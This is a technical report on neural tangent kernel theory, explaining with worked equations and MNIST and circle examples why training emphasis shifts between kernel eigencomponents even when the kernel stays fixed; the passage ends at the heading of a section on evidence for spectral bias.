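# Why a fixed neural tangent kernel still yields shifting emphasis across function components during training

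## What is the neural tangent kernel, and when does it stay fixed?

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is a function of two inputs that describes how a neural network's outputs change during training. Each training step adjusts all of the network's many parameters together, and the kernel summarizes the effect on the outputs. Its value K(x, x') measures how much a training step on the example x' changes the output at x. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced the kernel in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. They proved that as the layers of a suitably scaled network grow infinitely wide, the kernel approaches a definite limit at the start of training and stays there throughout. For the simplest loss functions, the course of training then has an exact solution.

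A network with a fixed kernel still fits some parts of its target function early and others very late, so changes in the kernel can't explain the difference. Explaining it requires being precise about what the kernel is and what it means for the kernel to stay fixed.

### From parameters to outputs

The list θ contains all the parameters, and f(x) is the network's output at input x, taken to be a single number for simplicity. The training data are n inputs x_1, …, x_n with targets y_1, …, y_n. A loss function measures the error of each output relative to its target, and training lowers the average loss. The most convenient loss is squared error, which is ½(f(x_j) − y_j)² on example j. The residual on example j is r_j = f(x_j) − y_j, and r denotes all n residuals.

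The error signal g_j generalizes the residual to other losses. It is the derivative of the loss on example j with respect to the output f(x_j). Under squared error it equals the residual, and under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, it is the predicted probability minus the label.

Gradient descent adjusts θ in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Shrinking the steps towards zero gives gradient flow, in which θ moves continuously and obeys a differential equation. The NTK then comes out of the chain rule in three lines, as Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, points out. Let ∇f(x) be the gradient of the output at x with respect to the parameters, and choose units of time in which the learning rate is 1:

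dθ/dt = −(1/n) Σ_j g_j ∇f(x_j)

df(x_i)/dt = ∇f(x_i) · dθ/dt

df(x_i)/dt = −(1/n) Σ_j [∇f(x_i) · ∇f(x_j)] g_j

The top line is gradient flow on the averaged loss. The middle line converts a movement of the parameters into a movement of the output at x_i, and the last substitutes one into the other. The inner product in square brackets is the NTK, K(x_i, x_j). It is large when the parameter changes that raise the output at x_j also raise the output at x_i. Collecting these numbers into an n × n matrix K, with the 1/n absorbed into it, gives the equation on which everything later depends:

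df/dt = −K g

Under squared error g = r, and since the targets do not move, dr/dt = −K r.

The equation holds for any differentiable model of any width, provided K is evaluated at the current parameters. The loss enters only through g. In *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020) stress that the kernel is a property of the model and does not depend on the choice of loss or training algorithm.

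### Components, with two training points

The matrix K mixes the errors of different examples, and its eigenvectors give the combinations of errors that evolve independently. Suppose there are only two training inputs, and K has 1 on the diagonal and 0.8 off it. The inputs are similar under this kernel, so correcting one output also moves the other in the same direction.

If both outputs are one unit too high, each falls at a rate of 1.8, with 1 coming from its own error and 0.8 from the other output's error. If the first output is one unit too high and the second is one unit too low, the two contributions partly cancel, so the first falls at a rate of only 0.2 and the second rises at the same rate.

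In both cases the correction is proportional to the error. An error pattern with this property is an eigenvector of K, and the constant of proportionality is its eigenvalue. Here the eigenvalue is 1.8 when both outputs are wrong by equal amounts in the same direction, and 0.2 when they are wrong by equal amounts in opposite directions. Every other error is a combination of these two patterns. For example, if the first output is off by one unit and the second is right, the error is half a unit of the first pattern plus half a unit of the second, and K multiplies each part by its own eigenvalue.

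With n training points there are n such patterns, v_1, …, v_n, at right angles to one another, with nonnegative eigenvalues λ_1, …, λ_n. Component i of a residual (or of a function) is the part that lies along v_i, and a_i is the size of that component in the initial residual. Under squared error and a fixed kernel, component i of the residual shrinks at rate λ_i.

A component may not correspond to anything a person would name. Jacot and colleagues computed the leading components for 512 handwritten MNIST digits, using a network 10,000 units wide. The top component was almost a constant function, in effect "all outputs too high together", with an eigenvalue of 0.0457. The next eigenvalue was 0.00108, about forty times smaller.

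### Why width freezes the kernel

In an ordinary network K is a moving target. The gradients ∇f depend on θ, which changes throughout training and starts from random values, so K changes too and differs from one run to the next. A network with a single hidden layer, which Liu and colleagues use as their warm-up case, is enough to see how width cures this. Let the input x be one number and let

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ_k c_k σ(w_k x)

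where m is the width (the number of hidden units), σ is a smooth nonlinear function, each c_k is a fixed sign, +1 or −1, and training adjusts only the weights w_k, which start as independent standard normal draws. Differentiating with respect to each w_k, multiplying and summing gives

K(x, x') = x x' · (1/m) Σ_k σ'(w_k x) σ'(w_k x')

The kernel is an average over m units. At initialization the units are independent, so by the law of large numbers the average converges to a deterministic value as m grows. During training, the velocity of each w_k has a factor of 1/√m, so over a fixed time each weight moves a distance of order 1/√m and the average hardly changes. The output can still change by an amount that does not shrink as m grows, because each of the m units contributes a change of about 1/m and these contributions add up.

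ReLU units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Chaudhari and Moura (2026) show in *Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks* that if training changes only the biases (the constants added inside each unit), the kernel for two inputs is, up to a constant, the fraction of units active at both. It can therefore change only when a unit switches on or off. Under squared error and over a fixed time span, the number of units that switch at any training input is at most of order √m, where m is the total number of units. The fraction that switch is then at most of order 1/√m, so the kernel drifts less as the network gets wider.

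### The theorem and its conditions

Jacot and colleagues showed that, in a fully connected network of any fixed depth, the NTK at initialization converges to a deterministic kernel as the hidden layers widen. This kernel depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the initial parameters. The NTK stays at this limit during training over any time span from 0 to T in which the accumulated error signal, ∫‖g‖dt, remains bounded as the width grows.

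This result assumes that the parameters start as independent standard normal numbers, that each layer divides its weighted sum by the square root of the number of units feeding into it, as in the example above, and that the training set is finite. The nonlinearity must also be smooth, with a bounded second derivative. Strictly, this excludes ReLU, though Jacot and colleagues doubt that the restriction is needed and use ReLU in their own experiments. Their proof also sends the widths to infinity one layer at a time, for convenience.

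Of these conditions, the bound on the error signal matters most later in this report. Squared error always satisfies it because gradient flow never increases the size of the residual. The signal accumulated up to time T is therefore at most T times the residual's initial size.

At finite width the kernel changes during training, but it changes less in wider networks. Jacot and colleagues compared networks of width 500 and 10,000 after 200 training steps. The narrower network's kernel had visibly inflated, while the wider network's stayed almost fixed. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, trained networks with three hidden layers on 128 MNIST images for about 131,000 steps. Theory limits the kernel's relative change to order 1/√m, where m is the width, but the change they measured fell faster, closer to 1/m. Their analysis also covers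 gradient descent with finite steps, if the learning rate is below a critical value.

Cross-entropy shows why the theorem needs a fixed time span. The error signal on each example never exceeds 1 in size, so its total over any fixed span is bounded and the kernel still becomes constant as width grows. But driving this loss to zero on definite labels requires infinite outputs, and endless training pushes the outputs towards infinity. Yu, Tian and Chen (2025), in *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems*, proved that at any finite width the kernel eventually departs from its limit by at least a certain amount, which does not shrink as the network widens. This is consistent with the 2018 theorem because that theorem fixes the training time before widening the network, whereas the 2025 result fixes the width and lets training continue indefinitely.

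*The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues, 2026) proved that a penalty for moving away from the initial parameters keeps the kernel nearly constant under cross-entropy, however long training lasts. The kernel also stays nearly constant without the penalty if the targets give every class some positive probability.

### The lazy regime

Width is one route to a fixed kernel. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, argued that the underlying cause is a choice of scale, often an implicit one. Their starting point is the linearized network

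f_lin(x) = f_0(x) + ∇f_0(x) · (θ − θ_0)

where the subscript 0 marks values at initialization. It is a straight-line function of the parameters, although it can still be a complicated function of x. Its gradient never changes, so neither does its kernel. Liu and colleagues add the converse: a model has an exactly constant tangent kernel only if it is linear in its parameters. Chizat and colleagues call training lazy when the real network and its linearization follow nearly the same path until training stops.

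If the network's output is multiplied by a factor α, a larger α means that the parameters move less to bring the outputs to their targets, so the gradients change less along the way. Chizat and colleagues proved this for a network whose initial output is zero, with the loss divided by α² to keep the time scale comparable. Over a fixed time span, the parameters move a distance of order 1/α, and the outputs stay within order 1/α of those of the linearized model. The result does not require a wide network, so even a small network can be lazy.

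They also give a rough test for laziness at initialization:

κ = ‖f_0 − y‖ · ‖D²f_0‖ / ‖Df_0‖² ≪ 1

Here Df_0 and D²f_0 are the first and second derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. The distance to the targets must be small compared with the distance over which the network's curvature would start to matter. For a network with one hidden layer, whether increasing the width makes training lazy depends on how the output is scaled. If the sum over the m units carries a factor 1/√m, κ goes to zero as m grows and training becomes lazy. With a factor 1/m, κ need not go to zero, and the network approaches the mean-field infinite-width limit, in which the units keep moving and the kernel evolves.

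Infinite width alone does not keep the kernel fixed. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020) proves that every stable, nontrivial scaling in a broad family either lets the hidden features change or puts the network in the kernel regime, but not both.

Experiments also show that wider networks need a smaller output scale to keep the kernel fixed. Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, trained deep networks on small pictures of clothing, varying both the width m and a factor α that multiplied an output already scaled by 1/√m. The kernel went from changing to frozen at α of order 1/√m. When they plotted test error against √m · α, the curves for different widths coincided, up to a rescaling of the error.

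Liu and colleagues reject the usual explanation that the kernel stays constant because the parameters barely move. Each weight barely moves, but the Euclidean distance travelled by all the weights together does not shrink as the width m grows. They attribute the constancy to the network's curvature (its second derivative), which falls as 1/√m while the gradient keeps its size. This scaling fails if the final output passes through a nonlinearity, and in general it also fails if a middle layer is narrow, however wide the other layers are. (Plenk and colleagues avoid the first problem by treating the softmax, the function that turns outputs into class probabilities, as part of the loss.) The correction is sound, but part of the dispute is about description, since the 1/α of a rescaled model can be attributed to either a shorter distance or a weaker curvature. On either account, training is in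 the lazy regime when the parameters move too little, relative to the curvature, for the network to depart from its linear approximation. Many networks in practical use fall outside this regime.

### What "fixed" covers

A fixed kernel is a fixed map from errors to changes in the function. The entries of K do not change, so neither do its eigenvectors and eigenvalues. The same error signal therefore shifts the outputs in exactly the same way at the beginning of training as near the end. In the two-point example, a shared error of one unit always produces a correction at a rate of 1.8, and an opposed error of one unit produces one at a rate of 0.2. The map is also fixed for inputs outside the training set. Halverson describes information about the loss as passing from the training points to every other point through one unchanging kernel. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical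 Physics* (2026), a topical review, compares the lazy limit to linear response in physics, where a system's reaction is proportional to the push it receives.

Even when the kernel is fixed, the error signal changes because it depends on the current outputs, which training changes. The product K g, which is the movement of the function at a given moment, also changes.

The right-hand side of df/dt = −K g contains only a kernel, K, and an error signal, g. In the lazy regime, the kernel stays constant during training, and so does the loss, the formula that turns outputs into error signals. What can still change, and is it enough to shift the emphasis of training from one component to another?

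## Why does the emphasis move when the kernel does not?

Under squared error, a fixed kernel removes some components of the residual much faster than others. Once the fast components are gone, the same kernel acts on a different mixture of errors, and most further progress comes from components that contributed almost nothing to it at the start. The equation dr/dt = −K r has an exact solution, which we can use to calculate how far the emphasis moves and when.

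### A separate exponential for each component

Write the residual as a sum of components, r(t) = Σ_i ρ_i(t) v_i, where ρ_i(t) is the size of component i at time t and ρ_i(0) = a_i. Since v_i is an eigenvector, K v_i = λ_i v_i, and the matrix equation splits into n ordinary ones:

dρ_i/dt = −λ_i ρ_i

ρ_i(t) = a_i e^(−λ_i t)

The equation for component i contains no other component, so component i shrinks independently of the rest, halving every 0.69/λ_i units of time. A component with an eigenvalue of zero never shrinks. Linear regression trained by gradient flow obeys the same formula, and a neural network affects the formula only through K.

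The solution also settles what happens at an input x outside the training set. Let k(x) be the list of kernel values between x and the training points, again with the 1/n absorbed. Integrating the kernel equation at x gives

f_t(x) = f_0(x) − Σ_i [k(x) · v_i] a_i (1 − e^(−λ_i t)) / λ_i

This is Chaudhari and Moura's formula for lazy training, written separately for each component. The part of the prediction at x due to a large eigenvalue is therefore complete early, while the part due to a small one is still growing long afterwards.

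A finite step of size η multiplies component i by 1 − ηλ_i instead of shrinking it continuously. If η exceeds 2/λ_1, the multiplier for the largest eigenvalue falls below −1, and that component oscillates and grows. The largest eigenvalue therefore limits the learning rate for all components, while the smallest determines how long full convergence takes.

Convergence theorems usually give a bound based on the slowest component. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) bounds the whole residual by its initial size times e^(−λ_min t), where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue (in units that absorb the book's output scale). The bound is correct, but it applies the slowest component's decay rate to every component. An actual loss curve is a sum of n exponentials. It is steep at first and flatter later, and this change in slope reflects a change in which components are shrinking.

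### Residual share and update share

"Emphasis" could mean where the error is or where the progress is, and the two come apart. The residual share of component i is its fraction of the remaining squared error:

s_i(t) = a_i² e^(−2λ_i t) / Σ_j a_j² e^(−2λ_j t)

For progress, take the average loss L = (1/2n) Σ_j r_j² and differentiate it along the training path:

dL/dt = −(1/n) rᵀK r = −(1/n) Σ_i λ_i ρ_i²

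Each component contributes its own term to the reduction in loss. Its fraction of the total is the update share:

u_i(t) = λ_i a_i² e^(−2λ_i t) / Σ_j λ_j a_j² e^(−2λ_j t)

Each component's share of the update is its share of the residual, reweighted by its eigenvalue. A component with a small enough eigenvalue can make up half of the remaining error but account for a hundredth of the current progress.

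To see whether the shares can stay put, compare two components that are both still in error:

s_i/s_j = (a_i²/a_j²) e^(−2(λ_i − λ_j)t)

u_i/u_j = (λ_i/λ_j) (a_i²/a_j²) e^(−2(λ_i − λ_j)t)

Both ratios are constant if λ_i = λ_j, and otherwise both drift exponentially towards the component with the smaller eigenvalue. All the shares therefore stay constant only if every component still in error has the same eigenvalue. That happens if K is a multiple of the identity matrix, so that no example affects any other, or if the initial residual happens to lie within a single eigenspace. In every other case the emphasis moves, although K does not. (The equations for the shares have the same form as the replicator equation of evolutionary biology.)

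The emphasis moves only in relative terms. Component i contributes λ_i ρ_i² to the rate at which the loss falls, and this contribution only decreases during training. A slow component's share of the total rises because the contributions of faster components shrink more quickly, while overall progress slows.

Researchers have used both shares under other names. Yeom, Lee and Lee (2024), in *Fast Training of Sinusoidal Neural Fields via Scaling Initialization*, plot energy concentration, the fraction of the squared residual along eigenvectors whose eigenvalues exceed a given fraction of the largest. This is the sum of those eigenvectors' residual shares. Each of their networks stores a single image or sound, and multiplying the initial weights by a constant made the networks train up to ten times faster. The rescaled networks kept more of their residual in large-eigenvalue directions throughout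 training. The kernels also changed during training, so the plotted curves combine the drift derived above with changes in the eigenvectors.

### When one component overtakes another

Let λ_1 > λ_2. Setting u_1 = u_2 and solving for t gives the time at which component 2 overtakes component 1 in update share:

t = ln(λ_1 a_1² / λ_2 a_2²) / (2(λ_1 − λ_2))

The numerator is the logarithm of component 1's initial lead, and the denominator is the rate at which that lead erodes. Because of the logarithm, even a large lead does not last long. Squaring the initial ratio of contributions only doubles the time the lead lasts.

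If λ_2 a_2² is larger than λ_1 a_1² at the start, the logarithm is negative and component 2 dominates from t = 0. Early dominance therefore depends on the kernel, which fixes the rates, and on the targets and initial function, which determine the a_i. Component 2 can dominate at first despite its smaller eigenvalue if the initial error along it is large enough, but that error still takes longer than component 1's to shrink to any given fraction of its initial size.

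The overtaking time also depends on the measure used, so a statement such as "the network is now learning component 2" refers to a definite time only if the measure is specified. If two components start with equal errors, their residual shares are equal at t = 0, and component 2 leads from then on. In update share, component 1 stays ahead for a while because the kernel's higher rate for that component outweighs its smaller remaining error. The speeds at which the components of the function move, λ_i |ρ_i|, cross at exactly twice the update-share time, again for equal initial errors.

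### Three components of MNIST

The three MNIST eigenvalues that Jacot and colleagues report, 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078, show how sharp the change can be. To isolate the effect of the eigenvalues, this example assumes that the initial residual has the same size along each of the three corresponding components and is zero along the rest. Jacot and colleagues did not run this experiment. One unit of time is one training step at their learning rate of 1. The shares below are percentages for components 1, 2 and 3, in that order.

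| Time | Update shares | Residual shares | Rate of loss reduction (start = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96 / 2 / 2 | 33 / 33 / 33 | 100 |
| 42 | 36 / 37 / 27 | 1 / 49 / 50 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 0.3 / 56 / 43 | 0 / 48 / 52 | 3.2 |
| 542 | 0 / 50 / 50 | 0 / 42 / 58 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 0 / 43 / 57 | 0 / 35 / 65 | 0.6 |

Component 1 accounts for 96% of the progress at the start and almost none after 100 steps. Component 2 overtakes it near t = 42, and component 3 does so about three steps later. Component 2's update share peaks at 56% at about t = 101, then declines because component 3 has a slightly smaller eigenvalue and retains its error slightly longer. Their rates are so close that component 3 doesn't overtake component 2 until t = 542.

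At t = 42, component 1 holds only about 1% of the remaining squared error and still accounts for more than a third of the progress. The last column of the table shows the price of the handover. By t = 100 the loss is falling at about a thirtieth of its initial rate, with 55% of it still to remove. (The bound based on the smallest of the three eigenvalues would have allowed as much as 86%.)

This sequence depends heavily on the assumption of equal initial residuals. Component 2 would lead from the start if its initial residual were more than about 6.5 times that of component 1, where 6.5 is the square root of the ratio of their eigenvalues. This is plausible because component 1 is nearly constant, so its residual measures how far the average output is from the average target. If those averages agree at initialization, a_1 is close to zero and the first handover in the table does not occur,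 but the slow exchange between components 2 and 3 remains.

### Do real networks follow the formula?

The table is calculated from the exponential solution, so its relevance depends on whether networks of finite width follow that solution. Jacot and colleagues tested one consequence. They set the target equal to the network's own initial output plus half a unit of component 2, so the initial residual lay entirely along that component. According to the theory, the function should then move to the target in a straight line, with the remaining distance equal to 0.5 e^(−λ_2 t) and no error in any other direction. At that eigenvalue, the distance halves about every 640 steps.

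Jacot and colleagues trained two networks at each of three widths (100, 1,000 and 10,000) and, at every step, split the remaining error into a part along component 2 and a part perpendicular to it. In wider networks, the perpendicular part stayed smaller, and the part along component 2 followed the predicted exponential decay more closely. Narrower networks converged faster than the theory predicts. Jacot and colleagues suggest that this happens because the kernel grows during training, since multiplying the kernel by a constant has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by that constant.

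The two measurements detect different failures of the fixed-kernel assumption. If the kernel only grew by an overall factor, the network would move faster along the same straight path. The path leaves that line only if the eigenvectors change direction, or if the eigenvector computed from the wide network is slightly wrong for the narrow one. The experiment could not show emphasis shifting between components, because only one component was in error and its update share was therefore 100% throughout.

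Chaudhari and Moura provide a wider check, using networks that train only their biases. They prove that the residual of such a network equals e^(−Kt) r(0) exactly, at any width, until a unit switches on or off at a training input. Units do switch in practice, so they measured the effect after 3,000 steps on 30 training points. As width increased from 256 to 16,384, the relative change in the kernel fell from 0.065 to 0.0028. The gap between the trained network's test predictions and those of the fixed-kernel solution fell from 17% to 1.5% of the amount by which training had moved the predictions. The target was an ordinary function, sin(2x_1) + ½x_2², where x_1 and x_2 are two of the five input coordinates, so the residual could spread over many components.

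There is also a theorem for finite width and finite steps. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, consider ReLU networks with one hidden layer and look at the leading block of components, those with the largest eigenvalues. After T steps, with high probability, the residual within the block is at most

2(1 − λ)^T × (its initial size) + ε

where λ is the smallest eigenvalue in the block and ε is an error that more data and greater width can make as small as desired. The required width depends on λ and not on the smallest eigenvalue of the whole kernel. A network too narrow to fit all its training data can therefore still fit the leading components on schedule. The result is an upper bound, however. It guarantees that components with large eigenvalues are fitted by a certain time, and it leaves open whether some component with a small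 eigenvalue might be fitted early too. The slowness of the slow components rests on the exact solution, and so on the kernel staying nearly fixed.

### A moving boundary

A real kernel has hundreds or millions of eigenvalues, too many to track which component overtakes which in pairs. It is simpler to compare each eigenvalue with 1/t, which Wang, Liu and Chen (2026), in *From Spectra to Joint Schedules in LLM Pre-training*, call a moving spectral cutoff. At time t, the factor e^(−λ_i t) is close to 0 for components with λ_i well above 1/t, which are finished, and close to 1 for those with λ_i well below it, which are almost untouched. Current progress comes from the components in between.

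Suppose the eigenvalues follow a power law, λ_i = i^(−α). Component i reaches the cutoff when i^(−α) = 1/t, so about t^(1/α) components are fitted by time t. With α = 2, fitting ten times as many components takes a hundred times as much training, with about 10 components fitted by t = 100 and about 100 by t = 10,000.

The update shares travel with the boundary. Let the squared initial residuals also follow a power law, a_i² = i^(−γ), with γ > 1 so that the total error is finite. The contribution of component i to the fall in loss is then i^(−(α+γ)) e^(−2t i^(−α)), which is largest at

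i = (2αt / (α + γ))^(1/α)

For α = γ = 2 this is √t. The peak is broad, though. Late in training, roughly four fifths of the progress comes from components numbered between half of √t and twice √t, which at t = 10,000 means about component 50 to component 200. The word "boundary" is reasonable on a logarithmic scale, but the network does not finish one component before starting the next, since every nonzero component of the error shrinks from the start of training.

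The boundary also determines the shape of the loss curve. The remaining loss is approximately the error in the components beyond it, and summing i^(−γ) over i > t^(1/α) gives a loss proportional to t^(−(γ−1)/α). Each component decays exponentially, but their sum follows a power law because there is always another component that decays more slowly. *Universal scaling laws in the gradient descent training of neural networks* (2021) derives such a law for linearized training with a constant NTK, and allows the coefficients to deviate locally from a power law as long as they follow one on a large scale.

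Wang and colleagues show that a power-law loss curve does not determine how fast the boundary is moving. They prove that the curve's shape depends on the total target error held by all the components below the cutoff, and that power laws for individual eigenvalues are neither sufficient nor necessary for a power-law loss. If the eigenvalues follow a power law but the target's coefficients fall off exponentially, the boundary still advances as t^(1/α), but almost no error soon remains for it to reach, and this part of the loss drops faster than any power of t. If eigenvalues and target error both fall off exponentially, the boundary advances only as ln t, but the loss still follows a power law.

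Their simulations also include sampling noise, which gradient flow leaves out. When each step uses a small random batch of data, this noise keeps putting error back into the components, including those already fitted. In a run with a power-law spectrum and an exponentially decaying target, the loss first fell as quickly as the noiseless theory predicts, then much more slowly, close to t^(−3/4), because of the accumulated noise.

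The boundary need not advance smoothly either. If the eigenvalues come in clusters with wide gaps between them, the loss falls while the boundary passes through a cluster and levels off while the boundary crosses a gap. *The Three Stages of Learning Dynamics in High-Dimensional Kernel Methods* (2021) predicts such a staircase for gradient flow with dot-product kernels, which depend only on the inner product of the two inputs. The predicted stages were clearly visible in simulations with polynomial targets, although the inputs had too few dimensions for the steps to be fully sharp. Plateaus and sudden drops in a loss curve can therefore occur even when the kernel never changes.

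How fast the boundary moves in real time depends on the learning rate. *A Solvable Model of Adaptive Learning Rate Rescaling* (Lavie, Lauditi and Pehlevan, 2026) analyses training in which every step has the same length, however small the gradient. In the limit of small steps, this changes only the timing. The network passes through the same sequence of functions, and so the same sequence of shares, but it moves through the later part much faster because the effective learning rate rises as the gradient shrinks. A loss that would have fallen as t^(−1/2) falls as t^(−2) instead. The acceleration ends when the effective learning rate reaches 2/λ_1, the stability limit for finite steps. Lavie and colleagues observed both the acceleration and its breakdown in linearized image networks, whose kernels are fixed by construction.

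If the kernel changes during training, the exponent changes too. *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) gives an approximate calculation in which the component being learned at time t advances as t^((2−β)/α), where β is a second number describing the task. The boundary moves with either kind of kernel, but when β is below 1 it moves faster than the t^(1/α) of a fixed kernel.

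Tracking individual components takes too much computation in large networks, but their average position can be measured. *Spectral Reach* (Nikolaou, Scheunemann and colleagues, 2026) defines the spectral position as the average eigenvalue, weighted by each component's share of the squared error signal and divided by the sum of all eigenvalues. It can be calculated from the lengths of a few gradients without building the kernel matrix. Under squared error and a fixed kernel, the spectral position can only fall, because the shares always drift towards smaller eigenvalues. Calculated from only the three MNIST components above, it drops from 0.33 to 0.02 in the first 100 steps. It barely changes after that, although component 3 has yet to overtake component 2, because this kind of average reflects large shifts in emphasis but not small ones.

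Nikolaou and colleagues found that the spectral position fell by orders of magnitude during training in Llama 2 language models trained on short stories and in similar models trained to predict image pixels. They attribute this to fitted components dropping out of the error signal, as in the exponential solution. However, the kernels in these runs were not fixed. The sum of the eigenvalues grew during training, too little to account for the fall but enough to rule out the lazy regime. The measurements show that the emphasis moves towards small eigenvalues in practical networks, but not how much of that movement a fixed kernel would have produced.

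### The same process, example by example

Components are convenient for calculation, but a training set consists of examples, and an example usually belongs to many components at once. Take two training points, A and B, with

K = [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]]

and an initial residual of (1, 0). The output at A is one unit too high, and the output at B is exactly right. The eigenvectors are again the shared error and the opposed error, now with eigenvalues 1.5 and 0.5, and the initial residual contains equal amounts of both. Adding the two exponentials gives

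r_A(t) = ½(e^(−1.5t) + e^(−0.5t))

r_B(t) = ½(e^(−1.5t) − e^(−0.5t))

The residual at B starts at zero and immediately becomes negative. Correcting A also lowers the output at B, through the off-diagonal entry 0.5, and at first B has no error of its own to counteract this. The output at B keeps falling until t = ln 3 (about 1.10), when it is 0.19 too low. At that moment the residual at A is 0.38, and half of it exactly balances B's own error. From then on, the output at B rises again, and both residuals decay towards zero at the slow rate of 0.5.

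Meanwhile the total squared error has fallen throughout, from 1 to 0.19 at t = ln 3. B starts with none of this error but holds a fifth of what remains at t = ln 3, and its share approaches half as training continues. In terms of components, reducing the shared error accounts for 75% of the progress at the start and 25% at t = ln 3. The opposed error overtakes it halfway between, at about t = 0.55. Both descriptions refer to the same two curves. The shared component vanishes early and leaves the opposed component, in which A and B have equally large errors.

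So a fixed kernel can increase the error on one example while the average training loss falls. Jacot and colleagues show that this average falls at a rate given by a squared length, which is never negative, but this does not guarantee that the error on each example falls. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) states more generally that for small enough steps the training loss always decreases, but other quantities computed from the outputs need not, and the test loss may rise.

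Something similar happens in language models, on a larger scale. In *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained models with 14 million to 472 million parameters and tracked the loss on individual tokens, the word fragments the models predict. Early in training, the overall loss abruptly began to fall more slowly. Around the same time, deteriorations on some tokens increasingly cancelled improvements on others. On a scale from 0 (no cancellation) to 1 (complete cancellation), the cancellation rose from 0.5 to 0.95 during the slowdown. That alone cut the net improvement tenfold, while smaller changes on individual tokens cut it by a factor of only 1.5. Mircea and colleagues call this zero-sum learning and attribute it to opposing gradients from different examples.

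The two-point example reproduces part of this pattern. In its late phase, the residuals at A and B have opposite signs, so their contributions to the parameter gradient largely cancel, which slows training. In any component with a small eigenvalue, the errors likewise produce parameter changes that nearly cancel. As the residual shifts towards these components, opposition between gradients should therefore grow even if the kernel is constant.

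Cancellation in the losses themselves is harder to produce with a fixed kernel. Once only one component remains, all the residuals shrink in proportion, so every example improves, however strongly the gradients conflict. B gets worse only while both components are still large. With many components and many examples, these periods could overlap and last much longer. But the language models also had changing kernels, a different loss and noisy batches, any of which might sustain the conflict between tokens.

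## Which components come first, and can the order be changed?

With squared error and small steps, the network finishes learning the components with the largest eigenvalues first. These components depend on the architecture, the initial weights and the distribution of the inputs. In cases simple enough to solve exactly, they are smooth functions, and researchers call this order spectral bias. In an image classifier, a leading component may instead depend on the picture's background.

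### Waves on a circle

Suppose the inputs are spread evenly around a circle and the kernel depends only on the angle φ between two inputs, as it does for a standard fully connected network. Rotating all the inputs together doesn't change such a kernel, so its eigenvectors are waves. The first is a constant, followed by cos θ and sin θ, then cos 2θ and sin 2θ, and so on. The frequency k is the number of complete waves around the circle. On a sphere, spherical harmonics replace the waves, and their degree replaces the frequency.

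Cao and colleagues give the kernel of a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases, with both layers trained. On the circle it becomes

K(φ) = [3(π − φ) cos φ + 2 sin φ] / 2π, for φ between 0 and π

Averaging K(φ) cos kφ over the circle gives the eigenvalue for frequency k, which determines how long the error at that frequency takes to halve.

| Frequency | Eigenvalue | Time for the error to halve |
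|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.507 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 0.375 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.101 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 0 | never |
| 4 | 0.0095 | 73 |
| 5 | 0 | never |
| 6 | 0.0034 | 204 |

For large even k the eigenvalue approaches 1/(π²k²), so doubling the frequency quadruples the training time.

The zeros come from the missing biases. A ReLU unit computes half its input plus half the absolute value of its input. Without biases, the first half is a linear function of x, which has frequency 1, and the second takes the same value at opposite points of the circle, so it contains only even frequencies. This network therefore can't represent waves of frequency 3, 5, 7 and so on with any choice of weights. Adding biases or a second hidden layer removes the restriction.

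### How steeply the eigenvalues fall

For inputs spread evenly over the unit sphere in d dimensions, of which the circle is the simplest case, the eigenvalues of a ReLU network's kernel fall with frequency k as k^(−d). The time needed to learn a component therefore grows as k^d. At high frequencies, a component with twice the frequency takes eight times as long to learn in three dimensions and about a thousand times as long in ten. Belfer, Geifman and colleagues (2021) proved in *Spectral Analysis of the Neural Tangent Kernel for Deep Residual Networks* that the eigenvalues fall at the same rate for residual networks, in which a skip connection adds the input of each block of layers to its output.

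The exponent depends on how the kernel behaves for nearly identical inputs. The circle kernel above has a sharp tip at φ = 0, and representing that tip as a sum of waves requires high frequencies whose amplitudes fall only as a power of k. An infinitely differentiable kernel has no such tip, and its eigenvalues fall faster than any power of k, by a theorem of Bietti and Bach that Belfer and colleagues use in their proof. Smooth activations such as tanh produce kernels of this kind, so a network with a fixed kernel learns sufficiently high frequencies even more slowly with these activations than with ReLU.

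The k^(−d) law applies to frequencies much larger than the input dimension, but in most real tasks the dimension is far larger than any degree worth considering. For that case, Cao and colleagues proved a lower bound on the eigenvalues of order d^(−k+1) for even degrees. If the eigenvalues scale like this bound, going up two degrees slows learning by a factor of about d². The number of components also rises steeply with the degree. In 1,000 dimensions there are about half a million components of degree 2, and n training examples can determine at most n of them.

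Depth changes the eigenvalues but not the exponent. In a residual network, a factor α multiplies each block's contribution before the skip connection adds the block's input. If α stays the same as the network gets deeper, the tip of the kernel becomes steeper in proportion to the depth, and deep fully connected networks behave the same way. A very spiky kernel is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, so its eigenvalues are nearly equal, except perhaps that of the constant component, and the emphasis of training hardly shifts. But correcting the error on one example then does little to correct the error on any other. In experiments by Belfer and colleagues, spiky kernels classified images and other data less accurately than flatter ones.

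If α instead shrinks as L^(−γ), where L is the number of layers and γ is between 0.5 and 1, the kernel keeps roughly the same shape as depth grows. If γ is above 0.5 and the network has no biases, the kernel converges with depth to that of a network with one hidden layer. The zeros at odd frequencies then return, so a network with hundreds of layers can be nearly unable to learn the components that a network with one hidden layer cannot learn.

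### The evidence for spectral bias

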